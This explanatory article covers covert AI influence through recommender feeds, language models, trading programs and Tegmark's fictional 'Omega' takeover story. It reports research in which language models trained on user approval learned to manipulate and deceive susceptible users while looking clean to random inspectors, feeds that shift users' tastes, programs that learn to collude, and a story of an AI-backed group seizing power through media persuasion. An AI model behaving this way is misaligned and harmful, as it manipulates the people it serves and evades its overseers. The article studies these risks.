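# Covert AI influence on society through markets, news media and children's programming

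## How an AI system can influence people without their noticing

Covert influence is influence whose source, purpose or effect is hidden from the people it acts on. Propagandists, advertisers and stock swindlers practised it long before computers, and AI systems now exert it too. Recommender systems choose and order the posts and videos each user sees. Trading programs move prices, chatbots answer questions about the news, and toys hold conversations with small children. Many of these systems work by predicting how someone will respond, and good predictions also help identify what will produce a particular response. Sometimes a company, government or criminal deliberately exploits this. At other times the influence is an unplanned result of pursuing an objective such as profit or watch time.

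### Persuasion, manipulation and what stays hidden

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through any communication, open or hidden, fair or unfair. The word usually implies that the persuader intends a particular change of mind. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, uses it for any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, even if nobody intended the change. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was assigned in 2022 to check the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory language. Lemoine came to believe from his conversations with LaMDA that it was sentient, though Google had never meant it to suggest this.

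Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. In markets, the word means trading or publishing intended to create a false price, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States define it in other ways. Neither persuasion nor manipulation has to be secret. A salesman can manipulate a customer who knows what is happening. Influence can also be covert without taking advantage of anyone, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level.

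An AI system can influence people who do not know they are dealing with an AI. Meta's program Cicero won an eight-game online tournament of Diplomacy, a strategy game based on private negotiation, and its 21 human opponents learned only afterwards that one of the players was a machine. People can also know that they are talking to an AI without knowing what it was designed to achieve. Users choose to talk to Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created, but they cannot tell from its replies that the designers optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation. According to *Artificial Influence*, it averages 23 turns a session, compared with nine in text exchanges between humans. Even people who know who runs a feed and why may not notice its effect on them, because they would have to compare themselves with who they would have become on a different feed.

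### From predicting a response to steering it

Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction of what a reader will click can affect the outcome, because the system that makes it also chooses what the reader sees. For each available item, the system can estimate the chance of the response it is rewarded for, then show the item with the highest estimate. This requires no theory of persuasion, only enough records of past reactions to make the estimates good. A trading program can choose orders in the same way, and a chatbot can choose phrases.

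Recommender systems do this openly enough that their arithmetic is well known. As CHAI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) explains, most large platforms give each candidate item a number and sort by it, and the number is mainly a weighted sum of predicted interactions:

score(user, item) = Σₖ wₖ × P(k | user, item)

Here k stands for each possible response, such as a like or a reply; P is the predicted probability that this user will respond to this item in that way; and wₖ is the weight the platform gives that response. Together, the measured responses are called engagement. The documentation that X (2026), formerly Twitter, published with its feed code contains this formula and lists fifteen predicted actions. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.

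Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X released more of the code in August 2026, including the parameters that weigh the different signals, but not the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post about that release, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. In an invented example, a pleasant post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply from a user scores 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 5 = 0.11. A provoking post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.023, or about 0.127. The provoking post ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to like it. The weights multiply one reader's predicted behaviour, not a count of what other readers have done,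 so the large penalty for a report does not mean that one report cancels hundreds of likes.

Such figures go out of date quickly because platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed of an earlier release. By December 2026, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows the code, put the weight of a like at 0.708.

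Platform owners rank content by engagement because it keeps people on the platform. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) cites experiments that Meta ran in 2020, in which chronological ranking cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group on recommender systems, calls the choice between engagement and chronological ranking a false one, since a platform can also optimise for long-term value to the user.

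What people engage with can differ from what they value. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study of 715 American users of X, which found that the ranked feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized effect on the ranking, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), and people often reply to what annoys them. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor and that X had since changed it. Bier said a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. On the blog's reading of the code, the change adds 15 to a weight of 5, a fourfold boost. The study was observational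 and used data from 2024. Finding out whether a feed changes its users requires an experiment, such as the one on X's ranked feed and political views.

### An objective that rewards changing the viewer

The ranking formula takes the user's tastes as given. Suppose instead that they move. A viewer clicks calm items 40% of the time and angry items 30% of the time, but after one showing of an angry item clicks angry items 60% of the time. A system that judges each showing by itself picks the calm item, since 0.4 beats 0.3, and over ten showings it can expect 4.0 clicks. A system that adds up clicks over all ten showings does better with anger, which earns 0.3 on the first and 0.6 on each of the other nine:

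0.3 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.7

An angry item gets fewer clicks than a calm one on the first showing, but by the second showing the angry items have a total of 0.9 clicks, against 0.8 for the calm ones. A system rewarded over the long run therefore changes the viewer's tastes, although nobody asked it to. Judged by the viewer's original tastes, ten angry items are worth only 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 clicks, fewer than ten calm ones, but the system does not take this into account. The short-sighted system is not entirely safe either. If it shows an angry item by accident, it then estimates a 60% chance of a click on the next one and keeps showing them.

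Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early account of the problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. They built a toy news service in which showing readers a type of article raised their interest in that type, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. They trained some recommenders with ordinary training and others with population-based training, which ran 20 copies at once and periodically overwrote the worst fifth with copies of the best. Both methods aimed only at accuracy. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it also caused faster and larger drift in readers' interests and faster change in the makeup of the audience.

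The drift itself proves little, because Krueger and colleagues built it into the toy world. They found that changing the training method increased the drift, even though the objective stayed the same. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak system may look harmless only because it is weak. A remedy that rotated the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in simpler tests but failed in the news service. In one of those simpler tests, Q-learning, the method used in many experiments on collusion between trading programs, also sometimes responded to the long-run incentive that its designers had meant to hide from it.

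*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a short-sighted recommender with one trained for long-run engagement by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Both served simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever the feed makes rewarding. The long-run system earned more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. Judged by the users' initial tastes, however, the same choices scored −0.08 for the long-run system and 1.99 for the short-sighted one. As in the simpler ten-showing example, the short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction as the long-run one, but less far.

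Carroll and colleagues then changed the objective to give credit for items that users would have enjoyed with their initial tastes, and for items they would have enjoyed with tastes developed on a random feed. The score by initial tastes rose to 6.21, while engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% below the unrestrained system. That drop would matter to an owner who depends on engagement. The researchers had designed the setting so that a long-run system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens in practice.

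Later work has tested parts of the idea, mostly on simulated people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest, so an inspector sampling conversations at random would have seen little wrong. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed only action and horror films to 50 users played by a language model. These users came to rate those genres higher, particularly after 20 pages of scrolling. This is weak evidence about human viewers, because a language model may reproduce what people have written about the effects of repeated exposure.

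A large short-video platform ran a randomised campaign to discourage late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged people to rest. Late-night use in the treated group instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, attribute the lasting increase to the recommender. Viewers responded to the celebrities, their responses became training data, and the system kept recommending related videos. On this account, the campaign revealed an existing appetite for celebrity material that the system had not detected because it had shown too little of it.

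Good evidence from real users shows that a brief, well-meant intervention can unintentionally redirect a feed for weeks. It is much harder to establish whether the viewers themselves changed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains why. Once a system keeps retraining on its users' behaviour, an observer can hardly tell whether the system has learned about the users, whether the users have changed, or whether the system has taught them to act in ways that raise its score. The jump from 30% to 60% in the ten-showing example would look the same in the click records in all three cases. None of the later studies provides the measurement that Carroll and colleagues found missing.

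Some researchers propose limiting the shift without first determining its cause. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would cap how far a system may move a person's preferences, both in total and in any single step, relative to a baseline system. The limits therefore depend on which baseline is chosen. Users might also protect themselves. In the mathematical model of *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people who deliberately ignore some recommendations can limit the drift in their opinions, though they also consume less. But they must first suspect the drift, and they have no reason to if the influence is covert.

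### Whose goal it is

The goal behind any of these systems may come from the owner, a paying client, an outside intruder, or the training objective alone. The owner's goal is built into the model's weights. A client pays to influence the output. *Artificial Influence* imagines a virtual romantic partner that answers a question about dinner by naming a restaurant that has paid for the mention. An intruder manipulates someone else's system by breaking into it or filling its sources with planted material. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a goal that comes from training alone. A shop's recommender learns to shift customers' tastes towards whatever sells, to their detriment, though no one at the shop intended it. Punishing someone would not fix this problem, because the objective or the training has to change. If the owner discovers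 the effect and leaves it in place because it is profitable, the goal becomes the owner's as well.

The size of these effects is disputed. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post, takes the danger seriously but judges the effects of existing social media persuasion to be "probably overblown" and notes that political canvassing has small effects, if any. It expresses more concern about systems that people spend a lot of time with, such as companions and assistants, and about training on naive customer feedback, which tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

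Even a small influence can matter when many other decisions depend on the result. An error in a market price affects everyone who trades at that price, and Krueger and colleagues mention that a forecaster who holds an asset can raise its value just by publicly predicting a rise. News supplies the shared facts that people use when they vote or argue, and exposure to a false story makes it seem more accurate later. Children's media shape habits that are still forming. Carroll and colleagues could compare their simulated users with the tastes those users started with, but a two-year-old has hardly any settled tastes to use as a baseline. For education, *Constructive Alignment* suggests using a human tutor as the baseline.

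## Tegmark's story of an AI that wins power through business and media

"The Tale of the Omega Team" is the fictional opening of *Life 3.0* (2017), a book about the future of AI by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. In the story, a small group uses a hidden AI to take over the world, mostly by making things that other people want to buy and watch. Nautilus magazine also published the story as an excerpt, titled *The Last Invention of Man*. Tegmark ends the excerpt by asking readers whether something remotely like it could happen and whether they would want it to; he does not present the story as a forecast.

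### From odd jobs to world government

The Omegas are a research team inside a technology company. At first, their AI, Prometheus, is very good only at programming other AI systems. They start it on a Friday morning and let it redesign itself, and by nightfall it can earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The Omegas have already opened thousands of accounts there for fictitious people. They earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on rented computers. They double their money every eight hours until they reach about $1 million a day, the most they can earn without attracting attention.

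The Omegas next consider the stock market but decide against it, because new rules on derivatives limit their options and selling their own products would pay better. Trading comes up again only near the end of the story, when investment firms notice that their algorithms have fallen behind simple index funds and that someone always seems to outsmart them. Tegmark doesn't say who, and he never describes Prometheus manipulating a price. The Omegas also reject computer games. They deliberately keep Prometheus offline, and a game, which has to run on the buyer's machine, might give it a way onto the internet.

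Films carry no such risk. After watching a few hundred of them, Prometheus can predict well how a film will appeal to different audiences, and by Sunday night it has made an animated one. The Omegas open a streaming site the following Friday, and within three months it takes in over $100 million a day. Their cover story credits the work to independent producers in places that few journalists visit, and they hire real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus. The network is "quite addictive", and the new series target "demographics from toddlers to adults". Tegmark writes nothing more about toddlers and describes no attempt to change what they think.

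The profits pay for technology companies, which the Omegas own through intermediaries, and then for free news channels without advertising. The Omegas deliberately run these channels at a loss. The channels employ good reporters, cover local news closely and expose real scandals. In divided countries, each faction gets its own channel with an apparently separate owner. About two years after the launch, when the public trusts these channels more than any others, the Omegas start using them to persuade. The channels show touching stories about old enemies, investigations of people who profit from conflict, and documentaries about nuclear winter. Online courses, some of them free for teachers to use in class, serve the same purpose through "persuasion sequences", in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion and makes them want to watch another, which is likely to shift it further.

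Support grows for seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Together they weaken governments and every other established power. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides with candidates Prometheus picked, and an alliance of the Omegas' companies gradually takes over the work of the state.

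The companies win power partly through media influence, but they also create jobs, pay for schools and health care, donate to politicians and bribe officials. Tegmark points out that the poorest half of humanity had earned about 4% of the world's income, so the companies could win their votes with a modest share of the profits. The story therefore cannot show what persuasion would achieve without the money.

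### How well models predict an audience

The plot depends on four assumptions: Prometheus predicts audiences well, its role stays secret, the Omegas can use the trust they earned through accurate news to persuade people, and nobody else has a comparable system. Researchers have tested the first extensively by asking language models to answer as particular people would.

Two projects from 2024 made the idea look promising. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues gave a model long interviews with 1,052 people and had it answer the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire, in each person's place. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own two weeks later. If a person repeats 80% of their answers, a model that gets 68% right scores 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. But according to later figures in *Synthetic Personalities*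 (2026), a model that knew only basic demographic facts scored 0.74, and the interviews alone raised this to 0.83.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, was the other project, and it concerned the effects of messages. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate Americans who had seen the material from 70 survey experiments, and took the difference in simulated answers between experimental conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, which was at least as good as human forecasters. When Nature published the study in 2026, the economist Steve Bickley pointed out that GPT-4 ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A propagandist choosing between two messages needs only the ranking. Bickley also warned that a model that refuses to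 write anti-vaccine posts could still pick out the most damaging ones that someone else had written.

Imitating individuals has proved harder than the early scores suggested. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", simulations of particular people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 studies, they asked both the people and their twins new questions. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, against 0.746 for simulations given only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.20.

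In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), twins running on Claude Opus 4.6 showed a related fault in opinion polls, missing the real results by an average of 12 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists voting history, religious attendance and 71 items from an earlier survey among the facts supplied about each person, but the model still often fell back on stereotypes. It predicted that 97% of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the World Cup, when the real figure was 42%. It also made the public too uniform. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of simulated Americans thought that China gained more than the United States from their trade, compared with 42% of real ones.

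Synthetic poll results can vary with the AI model used. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans in the real poll were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 70% in the synthetic poll using Opus and 100% in the one using GPT-5.1. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report synthetic results within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less familiar questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, though their findings agree with Pew's.

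A simulation can also give realistic answers and still get the effect of a message wrong. Suppose support for a policy averages 60 out of 100 among people who have not seen a message and 62 among those who have. A simulation that produces 61 and 69 is close both times, but it puts the effect at 8 points instead of 2. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this pattern in a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models reproduced individual answers about as well as ordinary regression did, but their errors on the effects were twice as large as regression's, at about 9 points. They did worst on behaviour. In one model's baseline simulation, belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.39 with climate action, compared with only 0.11 among real people. Li and Ji used small, older models,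 so current ones can probably do better.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from past experiments, which brought its predictions for unseen studies 26% closer to the human answers. Vivalt (2026) found in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* that newer general models do well even without such training. Vivalt gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 100. Its average squared error was 0.021, which is 47% lower than the 0.040 from always predicting zero, a method that does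 fairly well because many real effects are small. GPT-5.1, an older model, had an average squared error of 0.030 on the same studies.

Current models thus forecast average effects much better than they imitate a particular person or group. That makes them good enough for choosing a message for a mass audience, but less useful for the Omegas' plan to give each faction its own channel. Pew Research Center found larger errors for Republicans (16 points) and Black adults (15) than for the public as a whole. But a broadcaster with a live audience can show different versions to different viewers and record what they do instead of simulating them, as recommender systems already do with clicks.

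### Secrecy, trust and rivals

Keeping the secret is harder than Tegmark makes it look. Suppose that each person who knows it has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that 50 people keep it for two years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 people it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly 1 in 23,000. The Omegas avoid exposure by letting few people know. Their spokespeople, engineers and screenwriters each see only a part of the business that fits the cover story, and Prometheus does work that would otherwise need a large staff. This part of the plot is sound, because an AI that replaces employees also replaces potential whistleblowers. Having fewer employees is less protection against outsiders such as tax inspectors or competitors, who might wonder how a new studio produces so much for so little money. In the story people do speculate that the company has a powerful AI, and a disinformation campaign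 is enough to put them off.

The Omegas' use of trust is more convincing, because it does not require them to lie. Where governments censor the news, the Omegas' private slogan is "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." A viewer could check every report, find it accurate and still not know what the editors left out. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher, suggests in *Risks from AI persuasion* that trust might carry over from facts to opinions, because an assistant that is reliably right about things its user can check may come to seem reliable about things the user cannot.

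That is a hypothesis, and people often trust a channel's weather forecast without adopting its politics. Viewers who notice a slant can also stop watching. In Tegmark's story, observers notice a political agenda, but by then the Omegas have bought out many competing news networks. Viewers have few alternatives left, so the Omegas can push their agenda with less risk of losing them.

So the plot depends heavily on the Omegas having no rivals, but today's leading AI developers have close competitors. In Vivalt's test, the best model from OpenAI had an average squared error of 0.021 and the best from Anthropic 0.023, so neither company was far ahead in forecasting. Tegmark had noticed the growing competition by 2022, when he said in an interview, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), that "everyone and their uncle" was building large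 models. A developer could still keep a much stronger system to itself for a while, though probably not for the years that the Omegas need.

Tegmark's worries had also become more ordinary and no longer depended on a secret team. He spoke of machine learning tools that let "very few control very many" through media, and of technology companies capturing their regulators as tobacco and oil companies had done.

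### Influence without a plot

Barnes wrote in the days of GPT-3, before the large experiments on persuasion by chatbots, and drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. Barnes first argues that persuasive AI could be profitable, because entertainment companies want attractive characters whose behaviour they can control, advertisers spent about $400 billion online in 2020, and governments pay for propaganda. Persuasion is also easy to train for, because a developer can ask people what they think after a conversation. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 5 million hours of their time, or 30 million ten-minute chats.

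Barnes set a high bar for "highly competent persuasion". The developers warn someone that the AI they are about to talk to may lie and show them faked videos, and half the time the person still trusts it above other sources for the next few days. A lesser version is a companion that, after some months, affects its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. Barnes gave the first a 15% chance and the second a 30% chance of being feasible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods, but called these "very made-up numbers".

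The harm Barnes feared most could occur no matter who wins. Beliefs now pass imperfectly from parents to children and from preachers to converts, which limits how far any ideology can entrench itself. Persuasive AI could pass them on more faithfully. The ideologies that most strongly motivated their followers to spread and protect them would then do best, whether or not they were true. Parents who feared manipulation by another group's AI would have a reason to expose their children only to their own group's AI, and groups could become too isolated to cooperate. Barnes nevertheless judged this threat perhaps ten times smaller than the more familiar threat of AI systems that humans fail to align with their intentions.

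*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts less weight on persuasion and more on institutions' dependence on people. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictatorship needs guards who will turn up for work. As AI takes over this work, people lose a source of leverage they may never have noticed.

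Culture has had a similar safeguard. An idea that ruins its followers eventually loses them, which has limited the damage it can do. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of a society's culture, a harmful idea could survive with few human believers. Developers could also test stories and slogans for appeal faster than people learn to resist them, even if each developer wanted only a larger audience.

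Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed all this and tried to stop it would have to use institutions that are under the same pressure. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and public relations, which makes it harder for voters to protect workers. People also might not feel the loss. In a mild version of the scenario, they live well in a growing economy while their say in it shrinks. Similarly, polls in Tegmark's story show most voters' lives improving as the Omegas take control.

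The argument is strongest on why nobody has to intend the outcome and weakest on timing. It holds only if AI replaces people in almost every role and voters miss or waste the years in which they can still tax the new wealth or keep some decisions for humans. Competition makes such measures harder to adopt, but still possible.

### The case against mass persuasion

Barnes also assembled much of the evidence that people are hard to persuade. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, despite several years of expensive campaigning. Propaganda's measurable effects have mostly been small, about one or two percentage points of the vote. MKUltra, the CIA's secret research into mind control, achieved little, and people have long faked photographs without doing great harm. This resistance may have evolved because early humans whom any stranger could manipulate would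 have fared badly. If so, an easy trick that works on everyone probably does not exist.

But most of those propaganda studies involved slight exposure, such as a few minutes of television a week. Friends and partners probably influence people far more. Human persuaders are limited by the time they can give to each person, while an AI companion is not. Even a small effect can decide a close election. If a candidate is losing by 49% to 51%, moving 1.5% of voters from one side to the other reverses the result. But the opposing campaign can buy the same tools, and then much of the effect cancels out.

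Fragmented audiences are another obstacle, because no single channel reaches everyone. The Omegas run many channels, and AI lets them cheaply produce a version for each group. They would still have to win each group's trust separately, using models that tend to caricature the groups they imitate. For Barnes, however, fragmentation is part of the danger. Although it would hinder anyone trying to rule the world through its media, it would help an ideology that only needed to keep its own followers.

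Sceptics can add that large operations leak, and many have. But operations that never leaked are missing from the record, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process with no secret to reveal. Exposure also does not always end an operation. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, reportedly spent $1.25 million a month on disinformation during the 2016 American election, and its work became notorious. According to a leaked report that Barnes cites but calls "slightly dubious", troll farms linked to the agency were still running many of the largest Facebook pages aimed at particular American groups in 2021. Most troll farm operators, according to the report, were motivated by money and posted whatever got the most engagement.

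## Trading programs that learn to collude and to move prices

Tegmark's Omegas stay out of the stock market, but economists have studied how trading programs might move prices without anyone planning it. Their main concern is algorithmic collusion, in which programs earn more than competition would allow by trading less aggressively against each other, with or without an agreement. The investors who lose money can't tell what the price would have been if the programs had competed.

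Most of the evidence on financial markets comes from two simulation studies by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In one, trading programs that could not communicate learned to collude. In the other, programs that could plan ahead pushed prices past the assets' true value and profited from investors who followed the trend.

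### The simulated market

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) built a market in which traders buy and sell a new asset every round. Like an option on its last day, the asset expires at the end of the round and pays its true value.

Two informed speculators, such as hedge funds with better data, know that value before they trade. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, so their orders are random. Information-insensitive investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk, ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price falls below its usual level. A market maker sets the price and takes the other side of any remaining orders. It sees only the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, so it can't tell whether a large purchase reflects knowledge or chance.

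A speculator earns the difference between value and price on each unit it buys, but its buying raises the price and so shrinks the margin for both speculators. Suppose the price starts 12 below the true value and each unit bought raises it by 1. If both speculators buy 4 units, the price ends 4 below the value and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. Neither can do better by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. If both buy 3, the price ends 6 below the value and each earns 3 × 6 = 18, the most they can earn as equal partners in a cartel. Collusion is hard to sustain because a speculator that buys 4 while the other buys 3 earns 4 × 5 = 20.

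Collusion in this market therefore means trading too little on good information. It leaves the price 6 away from the true value instead of 4, and everyone else trades at that worse price.

### How Q-learning works

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of numbers, one for each action in each situation. Each number estimates the total profit that will follow from taking that action. After every trade, the program revises one number:

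Q(s, a) becomes (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [profit + ρ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation in which the program traded, a is the action it took (the size of its order), and profit is what the trade earned. The next situation is s′, a′ is any action available there, and "max" means the highest number in the table for that situation. Both ρ and α are between 0 and 1. ρ is the weight on future profit, and α sets how far a single result moves the estimate. The main simulations used 0.95 for ρ and 0.01 for α.

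Suppose the old estimate is 100, the trade earns 10, and the highest estimate in the next situation is 100. The new evidence is then 10 + 0.95 × 100 = 105, and the estimate rises to 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 105 = 100.05.

The program's only inputs are the current true value and the previous round's price and true value, so nothing in its table represents a rival. It starts by choosing many of its orders at random so that it tries them all, then gradually shifts to the order with the highest number in the table. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate simulations for each set of market conditions and let them continue until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

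### Punishment without an agreement

When noise traders placed only small orders, the two programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues also measure collusion as a share of the distance from competitive profit to cartel profit:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The programs scored about 0.75. In the example above, each speculator would then make 17.5, which is three quarters of the way from 16 to 18 and 9.4% above the competitive level. In the simulation's own units, each program made about 54 a round, and the investors who were insensitive to information together lost about 108.

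The two programs sustained their collusion with what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They could see the last price but not each other's orders. As long as the price stayed close to what cautious trading would produce, both traded cautiously. When it strayed too far, both traded aggressively for a short time, which cut their profits, and then returned to cautious trading.

Such a threat works only on a trader that cares enough about the future. Suppose holding back together earns each trader 10 a round. A trader that breaks ranks earns 14 once, and from then on both compete and earn 7. With a weight of ρ on each further round, holding back is worth 10 / (1 − ρ) in total, and breaking ranks is worth 14 + 7ρ / (1 − ρ). Multiplying both by (1 − ρ) shows that holding back is at least as good when

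10 ≥ 14(1 − ρ) + 7ρ, or ρ ≥ 4/7

That is about 0.57. At the study's value of 0.95, holding back is worth 200 and deviating is worth 147. The punishment does not have to last forever. In the simulations it lasted about two rounds, which in this example would cost the deviator 3 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.95², or about 5.6, against a gain of 4. A single round would not be enough, because it would cost only 2.85.

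Dou and colleagues tested the explanation by interfering with trained programs. They first disturbed the price with an unexpected order. An order 0.25% the size of a speculator's usual order had no effect on average, but orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off aggressive trading of about the same strength, as a trigger would. They then forced one program to trade too aggressively for one round. It gained at its rival's expense, and in the next round both traded aggressively and lost profit. In the most telling test, they removed the last price from the information the programs could use, and the excess profit fell to zero.

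Dou and colleagues give a rough account of how the programs come to collude without reasoning that a rival has cheated. During the random phase, large orders earn more on average than small ones, so both programs start by placing large orders and end up competing. The table then records low numbers for that situation. A large order placed when prices are calm leads to the same situation, so its number also begins to fall. It eventually drops below the number for a small order, which the programs have hardly updated since the random phase. Both programs then switch to small orders, earn more, and raise the number for small orders further.

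This form of collusion weakened as Dou and colleagues added speculators beyond the first few or lowered the weight on future profit. It also needs plenty of investors who ignore information. Without them, the market maker focuses on inferring the true value from the orders, so speculators must trade cautiously to hide what they know, even when they compete. They then can't infer enough about a rival's orders from the price to use it as a trigger.

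### Caution learned from bad luck

When random orders, or noise, are large, a program can also learn almost nothing about its rival from the last price. The programs still earned more than they would have under competition, and in the noisiest markets their excess profit grew as the noise increased. But when Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade aggressively, it took profit from the other, which did not respond. Each program had separately learned to avoid large orders, and neither was punishing the other for placing them.

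The fault lies in how the programs learn from losses. Suppose a large order earns either 30 or −10 with equal probability, an average of 10, while a small order always earns 8. The program's estimate for the large order starts at 10, and each result moves it halfway towards the new figure. (This learning rate, α = 0.5, is far higher than the study's, and the example leaves out future profit.) One loss takes the estimate to 0, so the program switches to small orders and stops getting the results that would correct the estimate. If the first large order wins instead, the estimate rises to 20 and the program keeps placing large orders, but a loss on the next one takes the estimate down to 5. Even after a long winning streak, two losses in a row are enough to make the program switch. Occasional random trials can correct the estimate, but in a very noisy market they mislead as often as they help.

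Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the price trigger "artificial intelligence". Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that under both mechanisms the programs stop acting aggressively and that "in the long run, it's good for them". In the noisy market, each program again made about 54 a round, but this time the investors who ignored information lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. When the researchers raised the noise further, the noise traders lost about 125 and the investors who ignored information made a small profit.

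An owner could reduce the bias by lowering α, so that one bad result counts for less. In the noisy market, a program that learned more accurately gained at its rival's expense. When both learned very accurately, most of the excess profit disappeared. Dou and colleagues also let programs choose their own α. The programs could settle on high values, which made them learn less accurately but kept their joint profits up.

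Accounts of the study differ on markets with moderate noise. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, says that collusion arises when noise is low or high "but not in the middle". The 2025 paper reports that profits dipped at moderate noise but stayed above the competitive level throughout. In both accounts, collusion makes prices less informative and the market less liquid, meaning that an order of a given size is harder to absorb.

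### Pushing a price past its true value

Unlike the programs in the collusion study, which distort prices by trading too little, those in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) distort them by trading too much, all in the same direction. The paper describes a market that includes trend-followers, who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who would normally bet against a price that had risen or fallen too far but have limited means to do so.

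The speculators are again reinforcement learning programs, now with a planning module. An ordinary Q-learning program chooses actions based on what its past actions earned. A planning program also predicts how an action will change the situations it faces later, so it can make a poor trade now to set up a good one.

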